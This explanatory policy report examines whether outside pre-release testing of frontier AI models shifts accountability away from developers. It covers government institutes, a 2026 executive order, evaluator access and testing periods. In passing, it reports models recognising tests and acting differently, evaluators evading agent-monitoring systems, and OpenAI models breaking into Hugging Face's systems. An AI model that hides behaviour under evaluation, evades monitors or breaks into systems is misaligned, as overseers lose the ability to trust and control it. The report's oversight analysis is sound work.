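# Does external pre-deployment testing shift accountability away from AI developers?

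## What is external pre-deployment testing, and what would a shift of accountability be?

In external pre-deployment testing, people outside the company that made an AI model examine it before its release. Most of this testing concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it. An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests the model or the developer's safety practices and is not owned by the developer. Some outside evaluators are private, and others are government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

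These bodies now test many of the most capable models before the public can use them. If one of those models later causes serious harm, the developer may point out that others had examined it too, and the people harmed may cite what the examiners found. The testing could move responsibility away from the developer or fix it there more firmly, depending on what the testers do and what "responsibility" covers.

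### Between training and release

During training, a developer periodically saves versions of its model, called checkpoints. It builds safeguards around the later checkpoints: filters, monitors and blocking systems that stop the model from, for example, helping a user make a biological weapon. The developer's own staff test the model throughout, and outside evaluators get access at some point. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), wrote that until recently outsiders often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. However, OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), described giving evaluators early checkpoints, and giving those who test for biological and cybersecurity risks the model both with and without its safeguards. Testing the model without safeguards shows what it can do if someone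 breaks them.

In late 2024, for example, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, tested OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They first ran trial versions of their tests on a development set of tasks. Staff manually reviewed the results and changed prompts and software wherever a fault in the set-up was holding the model back. Then they ran the full set, corrected the remaining faults, and ran it again. In one part, the US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 problems from hacking competitions. The model solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release.

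The 45% score did not mean that o1 had passed or failed. The institutes warned readers against taking any of their results as an indication that a system is safe or appropriate for release, and noted that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. OpenAI still had to decide whether the score represented an acceptable risk.

Scores also depend on the resources testers give the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the amount of text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the best score was only a lower bound on the model's ability. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation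 awareness. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples.

At the end of the process, the developer decides whether to release the model. If it does, it also publishes a system card, which reports the developer's tests and the model's known risks and often summarizes outside evaluators' findings. Redacting a report before publication can leave readers with less information than the developer's own managers had. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept redacting sensitive material, provided that boards and executives get the full text.

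### Who does the testing

Most of a system card reports the developer's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is typical. Anthropic tested the model against thresholds in its own safety policy. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic had called this kind of self-testing insufficient because it relies on decisions that a single private company makes about itself.

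A developer can also hire a contractor. Anthropic, for example, said it had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to build tests for its models. Such a contractor brings knowledge that the developer lacks, but the developer is its client.

Independent evaluators are further removed from the developer. METR, a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR (2026) relied primarily on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, for which Anthropic gave it ten business days of access. METR received no payment for this work. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The same terms applied two months later, when METR (2026) reported on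 Claude Mythos 5.2.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers one standard for judging independence. It concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff, but its conditions are useful more widely. Under them, developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. METR's unpaid agreement meets the payment condition. Anthropic's chance to edit the summary fits less well with full editorial control, even with METR's final sign-off. Payment alone does not distinguish contractors from independent evaluators, since OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and never ties it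 to results.

The remaining group is government institutes, such as those that tested o1. They can call on people whom a private evaluator cannot easily bring in. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read records of the model's attempts at the hacking problems. However, government institutes are not guaranteed access to models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the first time UK AISI had no part in the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

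All these bodies "test" models, but testing can mean evaluation, verification or audit, and the difference matters for accountability. As Brundage and colleagues use the terms, an evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination that gives assurance that stated information is accurate, or that the company meets a standard. Much of the outside work so far is evaluation. For instance, METR (2026) stated in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Recent laws on AI verification rely on a different body, the independent verification organization (IVO), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers against set criteria.

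### How the practice grew

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI informally gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers had signed non-disclosure agreements, could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and never saw the version that OpenAI released. UK AISI has run its own evaluations since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In August 2024 the US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says they provided for access to major new models before and after release and for feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements were not legally binding. The two governments' institutes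 then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, made further agreements in 2026. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that outsiders mostly tested models through external interfaces during these years. In September 2026 the leaders of several developers committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of an employee, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

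### The four parts of accountability

Accountability, as used here, has four parts: deciding whether to release the model, having to explain that decision (to regulators, customers or the public), paying for harm, and taking blame. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. The press and politicians assign blame by their own standards, and need not follow a court's findings.

The parts of accountability can be separated, as in this invented case. A developer, Larkfield, finishes a model, and an outside evaluator spends ten working days testing whether the model can break into computer networks. The evaluator reports that it does about as well as models already on sale. Larkfield quotes this in its system card and releases the model. Four months later, a criminal group uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Reporters ask Larkfield why it thought the release was acceptable, and a spokesman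 replies that independent experts tested the model and found nothing unusual. The reporters then call the evaluator, but its confidentiality agreement forbids it to discuss what it saw.

Responsibility for explaining has moved to the evaluator, which is not free to explain. Larkfield is still accountable in every other respect. Its executives chose to release, and the evaluator had no veto. The hospital is suing Larkfield, and journalists name it in their headlines.

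Other rules would shift other parts of accountability. If the law required a government institute's consent before release, the state would share in the decision. If the law contained a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some liability when it meets stated conditions, a clean outside test might be one of the conditions. Larkfield would then pay less, and the hospital, rather than the evaluator, would bear the difference. A developer can thus become less accountable without anyone else becoming more so, which is arguably worse than a transfer. A developer's accountability can also grow. If the evaluator had been free to publish its own account, there would have been two explanations of the release, and Larkfield would have had to answer for any discrepancy between them.

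Developers do not generally argue that outside testing relieves them of the release decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that third-party assessments complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but cannot replace them. However, the way developers cite these tests can be misread. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low and added that METR's findings were consistent with this. The claim is narrow and the judgment remains Anthropic's, but a hurried reader could conclude that METR had approved the release. METR's assessment concerned only the model's ability to do AI research and development.

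### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that outside review becomes liability cover, meaning that a developer can avoid or reduce legal liability or public blame by saying that others checked. Some of the reasons to expect this come from supporters of outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing than exists today, list "evidentiary support in court" among its benefits to developers. They also argue that audits would help companies that adopt AI show, before anything goes wrong, that they had taken reasonable care. A defendant accused of negligence would want such a record. The same group recognizes the risk, since it recommends safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing only in a form that avoids a "liability gap".

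Under the second hypothesis, the record of testing can be used against the developer. An evaluator records what a model could do on a certain date and gives the findings to the developer, who can no longer say after an accident that nobody knew. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, takes a similar view. It treats third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and public disclosure as ways to make developers more transparent, and transparency as a way to advance accountability. The safe harbor it describes would protect evaluators, whereas the one in Larkfield's case would protect the developer.

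Outsiders can use evidence from testing only if they see it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A developer that could publish favorable reports and withhold unfavorable ones would leave a public record that mostly shielded it from criticism, whatever the evaluators had found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements but cautioned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

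Both hypotheses could be true at once, of different parts of accountability or of different reports. A clean result might soften public blame, while a troubling one in the developer's files might raise the damages in court. Evidence for the first hypothesis would be a pattern of developers citing outside tests in their defence after harm, of courts or legislatures reducing what a tested developer owes, or of politicians faulting the institute that "missed" the problem. It would also count if developers cut back their own testing once outsiders had taken it on. The second gains support when plaintiffs, regulators or journalists use an evaluator's findings against a developer, when evaluators publish conclusions that contradict a system card, and when a developer delays a release because of a finding and has to say why.

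Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is a good reason to want external testing, but it does little to show whether it shifts accountability. In court, the developer could present the repair as proof of its care, while the other side could present it as proof that the developer's own tests had missed the fault.

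## What do government institutes test, and who decides on release?

UK AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with the developers. They can find faults before a model's release, but neither can forbid the release. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the White House had OpenAI hold back another. Several critics concluded that American developers now need the government's permission to release their most capable models. If they are right, the government now shares responsibility for the decision, and perhaps the blame when a release goes wrong.

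### UK AISI's mandate

From the start, the British government disclaimed responsibility for releases. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The department called AI safety a shared responsibility, meaning chiefly one shared between the companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. It wrote that developers had both the responsibility for safety testing and the technical means to reduce the risks.

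Three months later, the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) stated in more legal language that developers receive feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy" and that the institute is "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". A warranty is a promise on which the recipient can base a legal claim if it proves false. By refusing to give one, the institute warned developers that they rely on a reassuring result at their own risk. However, the document is a policy statement, not a contract, and the institute's agreements with individual developers could contain other terms.

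The disclaimer also has a technical reason. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the science "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification. The institute's staff could not be sure of drawing out everything a model can do, and they had found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Testing also varies in depth, so "tested by UK AISI" can mean quite different things for two models. Under the pilot approach described in the paper, a model first goes through a few days of automated tests. Concerning or surprising results trigger one or two weeks of more manual work, and a large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of expert attacks on the model and studies with human participants. The staff acknowledged that the automated tests might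 miss something the slower ones would catch.

The institute's 2024 agenda covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, AI systems that act with little human supervision, and the strength of developers' safeguards. The work on society went well beyond national security. In one test, staff described teenagers interested in French and history to a language model and asked it for career advice. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% when they were not. The institute acknowledged that its agenda left out other risks and that it could not test every released model. It chose the models it thought most likely to have harmful capabilities, and the risks where government expertise would add most.

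The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI's risks and to develop and test mitigations. It has influence mainly through what it tells developers and the public. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release in spring 2026, UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a think tank. Within a week, it published an evaluation warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. But the institute could not insist on the same access later, as its absence from the Mythos 5.1 testing showed.

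A commentator in Raconteur, a business magazine, argued that UK AISI "has not reduced responsibility" but has raised expectations of everyone involved, including the companies that buy AI products and must still test them for their own uses. This is an opinion about how buyers ought to behave, and some will surely treat a government test as a reason to do less. But it fits the institute's description of itself as "a secondary check", which implies that someone else has done the primary one.

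### CAISI's mandate and agreements

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said those partnerships were ongoing under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

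By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. The figure shows that government testing has become routine, but not how many evaluations took place before a release or whether any changed a developer's plans.

CAISI's remit is narrower than the one UK AISI set out in 2024. NIST described the purpose as understanding national security risks, AI capabilities and the state of international competition, and as "driving voluntary product improvements". Experts from across government can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so the tested system differs from the one the public will use. Such a test could hardly count as approval of the product, even if CAISI had the power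 to grant it.

NIST announced the agreements without reproducing their text. Its summary mentions no clause on whether a developer may present a CAISI test as an endorsement, who pays if the testing causes a loss, or who may publish the findings. Such clauses would matter most after an accident. For example, if an agreement prohibited developers from implying government approval, a company that cited CAISI in its defence would breach it. The nearest American counterpart to the British disclaimer is the joint o1 report's warning that its results did not indicate safety, but that warning applied to only one model.

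In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo, which added that CAISI was expected to continue evaluating models internally. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about the reported ban and wanted the research published where possible (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked the Commerce Department to justify the ban. He also asked about reports that CAISI had removed documentation of its agreements with technology companies and that the White House had ousted two CAISI directors.

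### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a new review. NIST's director has only a consulting role in the review, and the order does not mention CAISI.

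For the review, officials develop classified benchmarks to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA uses them to determine which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building falls into that category. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

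The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as a period before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, notes that the order sets no length for the partners' early access and does not define who qualifies, so a model could in principle stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review.

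Formally, the developer still decides on release. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Just Security analysis argues that the administration had little choice, since the order invokes no statute and courts would have quickly blocked a compulsory scheme without one. Under a closing provision, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so neither a developer that disputes its model's designation nor a person harmed by a model the government reviewed can sue on the basis of the order.

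Critics disagreed about the order's flaws. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it provided a basis for a workable regime but should have made that regime mandatory. The Brennan Center asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and the developer still disagreed. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would know that doing so without the government's approval might bring legal and financial retaliation.

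### The interventions of June 2026

The first such conflict arose before the review process existed. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on June 9. Officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

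Officials were apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed by PBS, said this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off. The order signed ten days earlier played no formal part. The Commerce Department used separate powers, and there was not yet a classified benchmark to measure Fable 5 against.

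The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on June 27, as MeriTalk reported, and lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (The Next Web) reports that it lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

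While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI paused the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, though it had not planned to restrict the model, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

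### Does the state now share the decision?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the government decides on release. The left-leaning think tank argues that several steps together created a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step did. The Commerce Department showed that it could remove a model from the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI complied with a request and then waited for the government's consent before a general launch. OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused.

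People with very different politics have described the arrangement as de facto licensing. An essay for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Some of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit, for records of the voluntary framework. The government had to describe the documents it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the resulting index. The index lists 28 emails and letters to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". Officials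 were therefore clearing early customers for months after the June confrontations. The companies seem to have proposed the names, since the government said the partner lists were derived from confidential customer lists submitted to it.

Releasing a model involves choosing whether to offer it at all, when, to whom, and with what safeguards. In the summer of 2026 the government influenced the last three choices. It delayed GPT-5.6 by about 12 days, cleared early users, and obtained security commitments before Anthropic's models could return. Officials ought to share accountability for these choices. If they had cleared a trusted partner that then misused a model, it would be reasonable to ask them why they cleared it.

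The government allowed OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. OpenAI could still have waited, run more tests or added safeguards, and it knew more about its model than officials could have learned in a few weeks. A government that can block a release is answerable for failing to do so, but the developer is no less answerable for going ahead, because two parties can each be fully to blame for the same mistake. Whether a court would reduce an approved developer's liability is a separate question.

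In practice, sharing the decision could still help developers avoid blame. An OpenAI executive told Politico, in a remark quoted by Just Security, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." Just Security's analysis interprets such statements as a bid to "borrow the legitimacy of the state" while keeping out competitors. A more generous interpretation is that developers sincerely want an outside check. Transformer, which harshly criticized the withdrawal of Fable 5, agreed that private companies should not decide what risks society bears, and noted that Anthropic had argued for a government power to block unsafe releases. Both interpretations can be true, because a company can want someone else to have the power to stop it and also use that power to deflect blame if nobody exercised it before an accident.

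The process was also less orderly than the word "licensing" suggests. A conventional licence comes with published criteria, a deadline, and a way to appeal. According to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval in June. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". GPT-5.6 was approved on July 8, more than three weeks before the date on the government's written framework, so officials did not apply the finished version of that framework.

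### What approval on cybersecurity grounds leaves out

Even if the government now approves releases, its approval covers only what it examined. The benchmarks in Executive Order 14409 measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, not whether it gives dangerous medical advice, helps someone produce a toxin, or deepens a vulnerable user's delusions.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose model shut down a hospital, submits its next model for the 30-day review. Officials find its hacking abilities tolerable and raise no objection. A year later, a family sues because the model encouraged their son to harm himself. The review doesn't show that Larkfield took care to prevent this, because the officials didn't test for it. Larkfield alone judged that risk acceptable, and it should have to explain why. If the model had instead helped criminals attack another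 hospital, Larkfield could at least say that the state had considered that danger and let the release proceed.

This is a good reply to anyone who would treat clearance as general approval. It limits the transfer of responsibility to one class of harm. But that limit is less clear than it looks, for two reasons.

The government's interventions went beyond the order. The safeguards at issue in the Fable 5 case were meant to prevent cyberattacks, bioweapons "and other bad things", as Ramkumar put it to PBS. Once officials have shown that they will use any available power to stop a release, people may ask why they did not stop a model with some other known danger. The government could answer that it never reviewed that danger, but this would be more convincing if it said publicly what it reviews.

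The public may also not notice the limits of the testing. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say that their models had successfully completed the 30-day security review. That statement could be true but misleading, because a hospital manager choosing an AI product might well take "security review" to mean that someone had checked whether the product was safe for patients.

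### What an unpublished standard does to responsibility

The administration finished the framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see it, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

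Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. The framework takes up seven of those pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the record the government cited on legal authority was a draft executive order, which it also withheld. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

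The secrecy matters most after something has gone wrong. Criminals might, for example, use a recently released model to break into a power company. If the government's testers missed the model's ability to do this, the question is how competent they are. If they found it and judged the risk acceptable, the question is whether senior officials showed good judgment. If the developer weakened a safeguard after the review, its conduct is at issue. If the model fell below the threshold and was never reviewed, the fault may lie with whoever set the threshold. Someone who can see neither the standard nor the result cannot tell these cases apart, so the developer and the government can each suggest that the other was at fault.

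The administration's motives are equally hard to judge. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop restrictions on military and surveillance uses of Claude. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. Some people therefore suspected that the export controls were further punishment, but the administration's allies denied this. The Center for American Progress conceded that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. If there had been a published standard, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 violated it.

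Some secrecy is justified. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and a detailed list of tests would help both attackers and any developer who wanted to train a model to pass them. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential for a similar reason. But a government can keep its methods secret and still publish its rules. De Mooy points out that American export controls have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes that officials publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews. She also proposes that each review end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons.

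She also proposes that if a review reaches its time limit, the developer should be free to release the model unless government officials invoke a specific legal power to restrict it and explain their grounds. A release after the deadline would then clearly be the developer's decision, and a continued restriction would be the government's.

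## How much can outside evaluators see, and how long do they get?

An outside evaluator can report only on what the developer lets it see, in the time the developer allows. Most of this access is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), said evaluators therefore have to stay on the companies' "good side", and he attributed short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. If a developer cites an outside test after an accident, it is citing a test whose thoroughness it largely determined.

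### From queries to live systems

With the shallowest access, an evaluator sends requests to the finished model and reads the answers. A dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, but a refusal or a poor answer proves much less, since the model may lack the ability, a safeguard may have blocked the answer, or the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that queries cannot efficiently cover everything users might type, so the results depend heavily on the evaluator's technique.

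Testing a version without safeguards helps to separate these explanations. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. On a test of practical virology, the newer checkpoint scored 52%, better than every human expert who had taken the test. This is solid evidence of ability, but SecureBio could draw no clear conclusion about how reliably GPT-5.5 would refuse dangerous requests once the filters were back on, and it did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. Even with the filters off, the model still had the refusals that OpenAI had trained into it. In one set of protein-design tasks it refused so often that few results remained to analyse. Sometimes it announced a refusal and then gave much of the answer anyway.

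Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read the raw text can often tell whether a model was unable to do a task or held back, and whether it suspected a test. But the evaluator cannot be sure the text is complete. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes one way it could become misleading. A developer who sees alarming reasoning during training might respond by training the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. After enough rounds, this is hard to distinguish from training the model directly to keep alarming material out of its text. An evaluator who has only the finished model cannot know how often the developer did this.

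Charnock and colleagues class everything up to this point as "black-box" access, because the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. With deeper access, evaluators could train the model further on their own data, which gives a more reliable upper bound on its abilities. They could also inspect the numbers it computes between question and answer. Such methods can uncover behaviour that questioning the model does not reveal. They also make it easier to steal the model's design, which is one reason developers hesitate to allow them.

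Internal documents and staff can fill in some of the history. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer with this access can check the developer's argument against its evidence and judge whether the public version leaves out anything important. But the developer wrote the documents, and sometimes it gives only an assurance. Charnock and colleagues report that, for one earlier evaluation, OpenAI only attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can give. They think only an audit of the highest grade, which nobody can yet carry out, would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

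Embedded evaluators can check some claims directly. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, carried out with Redwood Research, which also found new vulnerabilities. Either company could have truthfully stated in a document that it had a monitoring system, but an outsider had to try to evade the system to learn how well it worked.

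Even these evaluators saw only small parts of large companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood staff then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to GovAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger arrangement, in which six evaluators are to work inside OpenAI for four months, studying training, testing and internal use under "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this and three other agreements that OpenAI had signed, but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

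### How long evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The public record partly supports this. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and outsiders worked on GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its release. But METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, well before the newspaper's report, and three weeks with GPT-5 a few months after it. These figures and most of those below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects them from system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. The figure for Mythos 5.1 comes directly from METR.

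| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
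| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The periods have varied since late 2024 but haven't steadily shrunk. All of them are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers often don't disclose how long evaluators had, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

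Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious vulnerabilities, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. This matters most when evaluators find something surprising. Three working days with Opus 4.6 would have left UK AISI almost no time for the slower manual work that its pilot approach required after a worrying result. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of the same model 12 days before the launch. It expected to need significant time to develop its experiments and declined to give a formal assessment, which tells a reader more than a hurried finding that nothing was wrong.

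Testers can also get less done than the number of days suggests. Some told Axios they shared a single connection to the model with other evaluators and quickly reached its usage limits. Harder tests cost more. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said a cybersecurity test he had been asked to build would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Developers have a reason to keep the testing period short, apart from any wish to avoid scrutiny. Tests of a final or near-final checkpoint come just before release, so each extra day can delay it. Apollo Research considers this the biggest practical objection to such tests and argues that assessments during training would avoid it.

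### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had much better access than most evaluators get, but it still could not measure what it set out to measure. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, guidance on setting up OpenAI's coding software for the tests, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

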